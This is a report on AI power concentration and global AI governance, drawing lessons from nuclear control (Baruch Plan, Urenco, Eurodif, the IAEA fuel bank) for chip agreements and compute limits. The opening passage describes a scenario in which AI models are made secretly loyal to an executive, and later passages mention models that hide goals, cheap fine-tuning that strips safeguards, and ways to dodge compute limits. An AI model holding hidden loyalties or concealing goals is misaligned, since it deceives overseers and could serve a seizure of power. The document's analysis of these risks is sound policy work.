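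Such a group might act openly, by having AI systems put a president's orders above the law, or it might act in secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive tells the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, and eventually the armed forces buy weapons that have it too. Researchers have built simple models that hide their goals, but in 2025 Forethought judged that secretly giving a prominent system such a loyalty would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work that colleagues would notice. As AI takes over that work, creating a secret loyalty becomes easier.

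The spread of technology abroad does less to prevent a coup than to stop one country from outgrowing the others. Foreign competitors might have equally good models and still be unable to help people whose own army had turned against them. A group that took over the leading country could also block trade and keep secrets more ruthlessly than a democracy would, which is why Forethought thinks a coup would make economic dominance more likely.

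### The danger of wide access

Copying, open-weight models and rival suppliers make permanent control less likely, but they also put dangerous abilities in more hands. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, including those against helping someone make a biological weapon.

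Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, to nine countries in about 80 years, partly because of rules and alliances and partly because bomb material is hard to make. Enrichment plants and reactors are expensive, and inspectors or satellites can often find them. A group with a dangerous AI model might need only a few servers in an ordinary building. If such a model let a few people cause a pandemic, a balance of power among states would not deter them, because they might not care about retaliation or might never be identified.

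People who fear concentrated power and people who fear wide access can therefore support opposite policies for good reasons. Closed models and chip controls give defenders time to repair software and prepare for new diseases, but they also prolong the leader's advantage. Forethought, whose main concern is concentration, wants several independent organisations, but not everyone, to have access to the most dangerous abilities, so that no small group has sole access.

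How much access to an AI model is safe depends on what the model can do. Publishing a model that translates documents well weakens a monopoly at little risk, while publishing one that can design a new virus could be disastrous even if it prevented a monopoly. Allowing too much access or too little may be hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a government can break up a monopoly only while the government is still stronger than the monopolist.

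## International ownership of nuclear technology and fuel

Shared ownership can limit a monopoly on a dangerous technology without giving the technology to everyone. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material, but the Soviet Union refused. In the 1970s European governments set up two shared enrichment companies. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands gained their own supply from one of them, while Iran lent $1 billion to build the other's plant and never received any uranium. In 2019 the IAEA opened a reserve in Kazakhstan that holds enough fuel for about three reactor reloads, for countries that lose their supplier.

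### A world owner for uranium

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. The State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to help prepare the American position. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

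*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected leaving all nuclear plants in national hands and sending inspectors to check them. Under that system, an inspector would have to show that a legal mine or factory was secretly doing something illegal. If only an international body could mine uranium, finding any other uranium mine would be enough to prove a violation.

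They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, another metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. It would also run the enrichment plants and the reactors that produced plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could operate research reactors and eventually power stations under licence, using fuel leased from the authority and altered to make it hard to use in a bomb. The authority would spread its plants and stocks around the world, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own territory.

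The United States would share its knowledge in stages as the authority took on more work.

| Stage | What the authority takes over | What the United States discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | Nothing yet | Enough theory for others to judge the plan |
| Founding | Uranium and thorium supplies | Most remaining scientific knowledge |
| Industrial production | Enrichment plants and plutonium reactors | Industrial know-how |
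| Explosives | Research on atomic explosives | Bomb design |

Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The consultants reassured American readers that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition (quoted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

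### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946, added tougher enforcement. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "condign punishments", fixed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He also proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

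The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted disarmament to come before international control. He proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign geologists and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's treaty, the United States, the only country with atomic weapons, would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

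Gromyko rejected Baruch's plan on 24 July. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (nuremberg.media, 2021), a Russian-side account, emphasises that the central body would not have answered to the Security Council and would have decided by majority vote, at a time when the United States could count on the majority. The Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council protected it from being outvoted.

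The Baruch Plan has inspired proposals for similar AI bodies, but scholars disagree about why it failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI, including several on the plan. One explanation is that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another is that it failed because of a combination of Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. A third, suggested by Soviet documents, is that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

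The first explanation has good support, because the American consultants wrote that the United States would stay ahead if the plan collapsed. But a fairer timetable would probably not have saved the plan, because any version of it needed foreign officials to run mines and factories inside the Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb.

### Urenco's shared technology

National governments controlled uranium enrichment separately until Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands pooled their centrifuge work to end their reliance on American supplies. They signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 and founded Urenco the following year. Each country still has a third of the shares. The British and Dutch governments own theirs, and the electricity companies RWE and E.ON share the German third, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Urenco Ltd* (2026). Some shares have changed owners, but the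 Carnegie Endowment (2013) found that all the owners had come from the three countries.

According to Urenco's *Governance*, a committee of the three governments considers exports of technology and enriched uranium but does not run the company. Each partner country has an enrichment plant on its territory and access to the technology.

Urenco and the French company Orano each own half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which makes centrifuges for enriching uranium. According to *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2010), ETC supplies plants in France and the United States with "black box" centrifuges, which the operators can run without learning how they work. Orano therefore has no access to the design of the centrifuges it runs, even though it owns half of the company that makes them.

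In June 2026 Britain asked Urenco to help it produce reactor fuel for defence purposes, a request that is testing how much control the partners have over one another. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and the United States has been Britain's only supplier of highly enriched uranium since 1962. The United States stopped making the material in 1992 and has relied on its stocks since then. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) connects the request to doubts about future American deliveries.

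The Treaty of Almelo forbids Urenco from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs but does not rule out making it for submarine fuel. The panel found that the treaties let the other governments deny centrifuges to outsiders but give them no explicit power to deny them to a partner. The Netherlands, Germany or France could still try to block the supply of centrifuges through its representatives' votes at the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). The Dutch government has indicated that it approves, while Germany has made no public statement. The panel expects the project to go ahead, probably at a separate plant.

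Sharing the technology also gave more people a chance to steal it. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Eurodif, founded in 1973, kept the technology in France, which ran a single plant there under French law. Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran helped pay for the plant in return for enriched uranium. This arrangement made theft or military misuse by the partners much less likely, but they had to rely on France.

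According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, Iran under the Shah lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to build the Eurodif plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of the plant's output. At the plant's later capacity, that share would have supplied roughly seven large reactors. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. It held its shares through Sofidif, a joint company with France. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* reports that Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, which owned 25 percent of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect stake was 10 percent.

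After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government had little interest in nuclear power. It cancelled the agreement, stopped paying and demanded its loan back. France replied that Iran owed money for the enrichment it had ordered. In a settlement at the end of 1991, Iran got $1.6 billion, including interest, and French firms received compensation for their losses.

By then Iran wanted the uranium after all. France refused, arguing that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under the 1991 agreements it had "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium". In 2007 France also blocked Iran's dividends to comply with UN sanctions. A spokeswoman for Areva, the French company that ran the plant, later confirmed that Iran had never received "a single gram", according to Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French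 nuclear fuel plant* (2009).

| Country | Shares | Technology | Access to enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany, Netherlands | A third of Urenco each | Shared | Plant at home |
| France | 43 percent of Eurodif, including its part of Sofidif | Kept to itself | Plant at home |
| Belgium, Italy, Spain | 11 to 25 percent of Eurodif each | None | Purchases from the French plant |
| Iran | 10 percent of Eurodif, held indirectly | None | Contract cancelled in 1979; no right after 1991 |

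Iran cites Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it must enrich its own uranium. Iran itself cancelled the original deal, which complicates this argument, but France did refuse to deliver once Iran changed its mind. UN sanctions do not explain the refusal, since they came 15 years later, and they still allowed Iran to import fuel for light-water reactors (Perkovich and Goldschmidt 2009). Eurodif gave Iran a plausible civilian reason for wanting enrichment, though Iran may have had military reasons anyway.

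### Developing countries and fuel guarantees

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, revived the idea of international control. He later proposed that governments first guarantee fuel supplies, then place all new enrichment and reprocessing under multinational control, and finally do the same with existing plants. About a dozen proposals followed, almost all from countries or companies that sold fuel or hoped to.

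Several early proposals for guaranteed fuel supply asked buyers to give up enrichment. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable fuel supplies for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse the equipment to any country without a working plant. In *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an IAEA expert group wrote that an IAEA guarantee would probably also require recipients to forgo enrichment. In the World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, the nuclear industry offered extra assurances to countries that volunteered to do so.

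Many developing countries objected that these plans would take away part of their right to peaceful nuclear technology under the NPT. They feared that the treaty's division between countries with and without nuclear weapons would be followed by a second one, between countries that could make fuel and those that had to buy it. They also suspected a commercial motive. Yudin found that four companies held about 97 percent of the enrichment market. South Africa's energy minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, warned in 2006 against "another kind of cartel". Its ambassador to the IAEA, Leslie Gumbi, later repeated other critics' question of why the business should be reserved for a few countries if it was profitable, and why those countries were so keen to keep it if it was not. In June 2009 opponents on the IAEA's board blocked ElBaradei's request to go ahead with two fuel banks.

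Supporters replied that a guarantee need not require anyone to give up enrichment, and most of the proposals dropped that condition. Under the plan for the IAEA's own bank, members' rights to build or expand fuel production "shall remain intact" (quoted in Horner, *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*). The board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. A year earlier, eight countries had voted against a similar Russian reserve. Three of those eight had since left the board, four abstained and Pakistan was absent, so the new wording softened the opposition but did not win over any of the eight.

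A country can use the bank and still enrich, which meets the legal objection. The suspicion of a cartel is harder to remove, because the bank buys from established companies and does not help anyone compete with them. Dropping the condition that users give up enrichment also made the bank a weaker tool against proliferation. Fuel is only a few percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a country worried about its supply may accept the higher price of its own small plant. Pressure to renounce enrichment can also come from outside the bank. The UAE, one of the bank's donors, had already given up enrichment in its 123 agreement with the United States.

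### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The money for the bank came from outside the IAEA's regular budget. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if others contributed $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the UAE and Norway did so. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, these pledges cover the bank's set-up and estimated running costs until 2036. Kazakhstan provides the site, at a metal plant in Oskemen, for a rent of one euro a year.

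The bank's stock arrived in late 2019 as 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment, in 60 steel cylinders. Orano filled 32 of them, and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom supplied the other 28, which held Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant. About 68 percent of the compound's weight is uranium, which comes to about 61 tonnes. According to Jawerth, this is enough for one complete core for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three reloads of about 20 tonnes each. It would provide about two and a half reloads for a 1,200-megawatt reactor if fuel use rose in line with power. The commercial market provides more than 380 reloads a year, according to Rauf (2015), so the bank equals less than 1 percent of annual supply.

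Rauf lists four conditions for a withdrawal:

- A power plant has lost its supply of enriched uranium.
- The country cannot buy replacement uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- It has a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA and is complying with it.
- It has signed a supply agreement and paid the full cost of replacing what it takes.

The IAEA also excludes any country while the agency's board is still examining that country's safeguards record. The agency's director general decides on each request, and the country does not need an Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The recipient may use the uranium only at the plant that lost its supply. It needs the agency's agreement to enrich the uranium further, export it or reprocess the used fuel.

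While the IAEA was preparing to buy the uranium, some supplier governments wanted to keep consent rights over it. A supplier with such a right could have stopped the bank from helping a country it disliked. IAEA staff objected, and Rauf urged the agency to buy only uranium free of these rights.

The plant's operator reported in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that no country had asked for any of the uranium since the bank opened. The bank's founders meant it to be a last resort, so the lack of requests doesn't mean it has failed, but its ability to deliver in a crisis is still unproven.

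### Who can still cut off supply

Under the Baruch Plan, no government could have cut off another's reactor fuel, because an international authority would have owned all of it. But the authority could have refused to lease fuel, and a country that was outvoted might have had no way to stop it. The plan failed, so supplier countries kept their power over fuel, and the United States was later able to withhold it from India's Tarapur reactors.

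Urenco freed its three founding countries from relying on American enrichment. It also gave other countries another seller, so they would suffer less if any one supplier cut them off. Urenco could still refuse to supply them, because the founders' governments supervise its exports. Eurodif left France to decide whether to supply its partners with enriched uranium. Belgium, Italy and Spain had no more access to the technology than Iran did, and their better relations with France probably protected them more than their shares did.

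The bank in Kazakhstan can delay the effects of a cut-off for a country with one or two reactors. Hungary's four older reactors produce about 2,000 megawatts together, so the entire stock would last them around 18 months. The four planned at Akkuyu in Turkey would use it up in less than eight months. The bank supplies only enriched uranium, which a factory must still turn into fuel assemblies. If Rosatom refused to make assemblies for its newest reactors, and no other company had learned to, those reactors could not use the uranium right away. India could not have used such a bank to keep Tarapur supplied in 1980, because it had refused the full safeguards that the bank requires.

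A British scheme deals with supply cut-offs more directly. The IAEA describes the scheme's model agreement, in which the supplier's government promises not to interrupt enrichment services as long as the buyer meets its international obligations and the supplier's published export standards. The government gives up the option of stopping fuel over an unrelated dispute, but the promise binds only governments that sign it. Russia offers a reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, which is larger than the one in Kazakhstan. But Russia would have to deliver the uranium to St Petersburg at the IAEA's request, so the reserve gives little protection to a country in a dispute with Russia.

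## Proposals for sharing or limiting control of AI

No global body inspects AI data centres, controls who may buy advanced chips or guarantees any country access to a model. Researchers have proposed ways to do some of these things, and many of their proposals are copied from the nuclear rules. Most rely on controlling chips, because few companies can make the best ones and a government can count them, whereas anyone who has a model can copy it. By late 2026 governments had set up a UN scientific panel and begun talks, and several were supporting data centres of their own, but they had not agreed on any binding international limit on AI training.

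The main proposals differ in who would hold the technology and who could deny it to others.

| Proposal | Who would hold chips and models | Who could cut off access | What other countries would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agency and chip agreement | Companies in countries that follow the rules | Chip-producing countries | Chips, if they accept the rules, and help in using AI |
| Global limit on training | Companies, up to a fixed limit | An international body that licenses chips | Protection from dangerous models |
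| Open models on monitored chips | Anyone with suitable chips | Several authorities acting together | Models to download and some help with computing |
| Coalition of democracies | Companies in member countries | Mainly the United States | Less favourable access to chips |
| National programmes | Companies on home soil, often foreign ones | Foreign chip suppliers and owners | Usually nothing |

### An agency backed by a chip agreement

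Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described the most complete plan modeled on nuclear controls. Each country would regulate its own largest training runs, an international agency would check that regulation, and chip-producing countries would sell the best chips only to countries that passed the check. Belfield also proposed a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, which could go ahead without the rest of the plan.

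The national rules would apply to models trained with more than about 10²⁶ calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A developer would have to notify the government before training, have outsiders assess the risks, protect the model against theft and submit it to tests before release. Belfield chose this threshold because a developer can estimate the amount of computation in advance, while a model's dangerous abilities may become clear only after training. Few companies can afford training runs this large, so the rules would not apply to most of the industry.

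Like the IAEA, the International AI Agency would have three tasks: setting safety standards, checking that members follow them, and helping members benefit from the technology. It would start by comparing companies' published promises with independent test results. Later it would monitor large data centres remotely and perhaps send inspectors. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but did not settle on a standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

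The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate. Under Article III of the NPT, members may export nuclear material and processing equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply. Similarly, members of the agreement would not sell large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that lost access could regain it by following the rules.

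To prevent smuggling, every advanced chip would have a number in a registry. Belfield thought reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one, because these companies can easily track and report their transfers. Only about one chip in 400,000 is this advanced, so the rules would not affect the vast majority of chips. Auditors would make random visits to check the registry. To help verify a chip's location, a trusted computer could also send it a coded request and time the response. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip were moved 8,000 kilometres further away, the round trip would take at least 80 milliseconds longer. Future chips might also require several parties' approval before a large training run, which would give each party a veto.

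Importing countries would join to keep buying chips, which they cannot usefully stockpile for long because newer ones soon outperform them. Belfield argued that the producing countries would join because they already restrict sales to China. They would also want to prevent "compute havens", where lax rules would attract developers as tax havens attract money.

This argument is weaker than it was in 2024. Belfield expected the United States to keep strengthening its export controls for security reasons. It has since approved large sales to China and the Gulf in return for revenue, investment and limits on Chinese equipment. The limits it restored in November 2026 suggest it still values control over chips, but a chip agreement would require it to share that control and to sell to any country that met the rules.

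Belfield also thought the agency would probably begin without China, because of Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could check American allies, but it could not tell them what China, the United States' main competitor, was doing.

### How far AI training resembles uranium enrichment

Belfield's plan depends on a comparison between AI training and uranium enrichment. Both use a large, expensive plant to turn an input into something much more dangerous, and both rely on a small number of suppliers. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The largest training sites are also hard to hide. If past growth continued, a leading model in 2030 would need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts and about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's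 leading model of 2023.

The comparison between nuclear technology and AI works well for finding plants and counting machines, but less well for checking what the machines have done. An inspector can weigh what enters and leaves an enrichment plant. If the waste still contains 0.25 percent uranium-235, 1,000 kg of natural uranium should produce about 97 kg enriched to 5 percent and 903 kg of waste. If the inspector finds only 80 kg of product, some is missing.

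Training an AI model produces no material that inspectors could weigh. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days. That is enough to train three models at Belfield's threshold, but an inspector who had only counted the chips could not tell whether the owner had trained models or answered customers' questions. The agency would need reliable records from the chips, and companies would worry about what those records revealed.

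Hatz found similar doubts throughout the research that uses nuclear history as a guide to AI. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and software is even harder to detect. One of the more optimistic studies in that review argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become no harder than with a nuclear one, but only if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods for checking in advance.

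AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. The IAEA still uses 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. A limit on computation goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. Regulators could lower the limit, but they would then have many more companies to watch.

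Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments ran the first nuclear programmes. Governments that signed an AI treaty would therefore have to make these companies comply. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies might do the same. Belfield, however, expects regulators to deal with only five to ten very large companies, which would rather follow one set of rules than a dozen.

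The most serious difference between AI and nuclear technology is that AI models can be copied, which Hatz notes has no close nuclear equivalent. A chip agreement could slow the training of future models and limit how widely people ran existing ones, but it could not recall a published or stolen model.

After Hiroshima, governments agreed that nuclear weapons were extraordinarily dangerous, but they have not agreed that AI is. Belfield hopes that testing will provide the evidence they need to agree. But according to one study in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb from everyone else. A broad AI agreement is unlikely, according to the same study, until the leading countries see a similar interest in restraint.

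Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. On this evidence, the nuclear record supports tracking advanced chips, but gives much less support to the idea that an agency could certify what every large data centre does.

### A global limit on training

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter system, the Compute Pause Button, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. It would let an international body stop any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. They fear that people could permanently lose control of a sufficiently advanced AI system, so testing a model after training might be too late.

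They do not settle on a limit, but they mention 10²⁵ calculations, a figure from existing proposals. Training GPT-4 took about twice that, so a halt at this level would prevent anyone from training a new model on the scale of the leading ones.

One way to enforce the limit is to license each chip for a fixed number of calculations. The chip would then stop or slow down until its owner got a new licence. A licence for 10²¹ calculations would last an H100 about 12 days at full speed. The owner could load licences from a physical device, so the method would work in a data centre with no internet connection. Chipmakers could add a simple version to existing chips within about a year through a software update, but skilled attackers might defeat it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years to develop.

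A developer could try to avoid the limit by dividing one long training run into many short ones, each starting from the model the last one produced. The proposed solution is for chips to attach a signed record to their results, so that inspectors could add up all the computation used to produce a finished model. Limiting the connections between chips would be less effective, because researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that developers can train large models with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between machines.

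The plan also includes production quotas for advanced chips, a global register of where they go, and identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing. Together, these measures would give the international body more power than the IAEA, which cannot switch off a reactor. The body could stop all of a chip's work, including harmless work for a hospital or a bank, by refusing to renew the chip's licence.

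Al Ramiah and colleagues want to develop the tools before a crisis, and do not assume that governments are ready to agree. The leading countries seem unlikely to accept such a limit now. The most advanced would give up part of its lead, and the others might suspect that the limit was meant to keep them behind. They might agree if a serious accident convinced them that an uncontrolled model threatened its owner as much as anyone else. Even then, a determined country might leave, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. For countries without advanced AI, the plan offers safety and possibly help with inspections, but no right to chips or models.

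### Open models on monitored chips

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions can make AI less safe if people have no approved alternative. They may buy smuggled chips, run unmonitored copies of models, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Gomes proposes letting open-weight models circulate and building safeguards into the chips. Most poorer countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it on ordinary servers.

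Under this plan, new chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body. A chip that failed to report would lose some abilities but would not shut down immediately. The most capable models would run only on approved machines. This last rule fits badly with the aim of independence, because a country could not fully control a model that needed outside approval to run.

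Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it further on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to an open model and, through OpenAI's service, to a closed one, so keeping a model closed does not remove the danger. But a company can watch for such attempts on its service and block them, which it cannot do with a downloaded copy.

Shared computing is a small part of the plan. Development banks could pay for trials of monitored chips in health care, farming and education, and regional organisations such as the African Union could do the monitoring. Gomes also repeats an earlier suggestion that several governments build large computing facilities together for poorer countries. The paper does not specify the facilities' budget or size, or how computing time would be divided among users.

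To prevent abuse, several authorities would have to approve any order to restrict chips. The system would log every order for independent auditors, and civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body. The rules would expire unless governments renewed them. Chipmakers might accept the system if it opened more export markets or replaced many national standards with one. Chips already in use would remain largely outside the system for years.

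### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose network of democracies with no treaty or central organisation. Members would speed up approval of each other's data centre investments, secure critical minerals together, cooperate on safety research and set common rules for reporting accidents. The United States could also give members better access to chips by negotiating a version of the diffusion framework with allies.

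The United States would gain electricity, factories and places to build. It generates about 4,300 terawatt-hours a year, compared with China's 9,500, but a coalition that included India and the main American allies would generate well over China's total. The allies would gain investment and, the Carnegie researchers hope, a say in how AI develops.

Members would have only an informal say, with no vote and no guaranteed supply. The United States could still cut them off, as it did in June 2026 when it refused Britain an exemption. The researchers expect countries that contribute power, capital or skills to have the most influence, so a poor democracy with little of these would have hardly any influence.

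Belfield's joint AI project would give allies a firmer position. It would train the most advanced models at shared facilities under several governments, with companies as partners. The plan is based on the American-led F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that paid more got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. In Belfield's judgement, the joint project beats a purely private or national one on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but comes last on feasibility. The F-35 example is not entirely reassuring, because the jet's foreign buyers still rely on the United States for software and spare parts.

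Allies could threaten to start their own project with Dutch chipmaking machines, Asian factories and British and Canadian researchers. Belfield doubts the threat would be convincing, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection.

Either form of cooperation would leave China out. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a clear lead for democracies would reduce the pressure on developers to take risks with safety. But China might respond by developing AI faster, which could make both sides less careful.

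### National and regional programmes

Governments have made the most progress on domestic programmes, because these need nobody else's consent. The European Union plans to build up to five "Gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, and received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025. By that December, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips, while the European Commission had not published its formal call for proposals. Construction of the Gigafactories had not begun by June 2026.

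France has announced €109 billion of AI investment commitments and prepared sites that already have land permits. Britain's AI Growth Zones offer cheaper electricity and faster planning decisions, and could shorten the wait for a grid connection by up to five years. India offers data centre operators a 20-year tax holiday. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the tax holiday could save a 100-megawatt centre more than half a billion dollars, and they consider faster permits a cheaper way to attract investment.

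These programmes increase domestic computing capacity but do not make countries self-sufficient. The Indian tax holiday benefits foreign operators, and all the programmes need imported chips. They would be most useful in a cut-off if the government had secured some of the chips for essential services and had an open-weight model to run on them. A target for total computing capacity does not guarantee either.

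### Permanent ranks among countries

Critics argue that these clubs of advanced states would divide the world into countries that make the rules and countries that follow them. Hatz reports the same criticism of the nuclear regime, and Belfield accepts that it could apply to the chip agreement.

The agreement's rules are fairer than the NPT's, but their enforcement would be unequal. The NPT's list of nuclear-weapon states is closed, whereas any country could qualify for chips by regulating AI properly. American data centres would also face inspection, while the NPT does not require the recognised nuclear powers to accept full safeguards. However, members could stop selling chips to Kenya if it broke the rules, whereas enforcing them against the United States would require Taiwan and the Netherlands to act against the country that protects them. Poor countries could also be unable to afford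 the chips even if they followed every rule.

Defenders of restrictions reply that wider access spreads dangerous abilities. This is a strong reason for restricting a few models and very large training runs, but it does not justify denying a country the computing it needs to examine medical scans. A club that restricted only the most dangerous systems, published its conditions and paid for ordinary computing in poorer countries would be much easier to defend. None of these proposals includes a funded commitment to pay for that computing.

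### Rules for suppliers, companies and leaders

Governments could also leave ownership of the chips unchanged and reduce the harm a supplier can do. Using the British scheme for enriched uranium as a model, a supplier's government could promise not to interrupt AI services as long as the customer met published conditions. It would need an exception for emergencies, because 90 days' notice of a dangerous fault would give attackers that long to exploit it. The exception could cover only the dangerous functions and expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed it. Such a rule would have given Anthropic's foreign customers some protection in June 2026 only if the United States had been willing to bind itself.

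Customers are safer if they can move quickly to another supplier. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch and to end switching charges by January 2027. Data is easier to move than a specially adapted model, because a closed model's parameters stay with its developer. Gomes wants open standards for the proposed safeguards in chips, so that no single manufacturer could control them.

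Competition authorities can act against contracts and mergers that trap customers. In July 2025 Britain's authority concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well and recommended a closer investigation of Amazon and Microsoft. More competition would help a customer whose supplier raised prices or closed its account, but it would not help against a government order that covered every American supplier.

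None of this would stop a company's own leaders, or a government, from using AI to seize power. Forethought recommends that developers forbid their models to assist in a coup and test them for hidden loyalties. Governments would need similar rules for military AI. Outside auditors would have to check the models and the records of their use, because the people giving improper orders might also control the internal checks. Belfield sees the same danger in a national AI project and would reduce it by involving several democratic governments.

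### What governments had decided by late 2026

The United Nations has created two institutions for AI, neither of which can inspect a data centre or allocate chips. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, first met in March 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned in July that by the time the evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

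The UN's AI panel could supply some of the shared understanding that nuclear negotiators had after Hiroshima. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* cautions that the panel must stay free of political influence while producing work that governments will accept. It adds that similar bodies have lost authority when they failed to do both.

The other institution is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It brought governments, companies, academics and campaigners to Geneva for two days in July, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). By November, new co-chairs were preparing a second meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

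The United States and China have also begun talks on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding, but it does not limit what either country may build.

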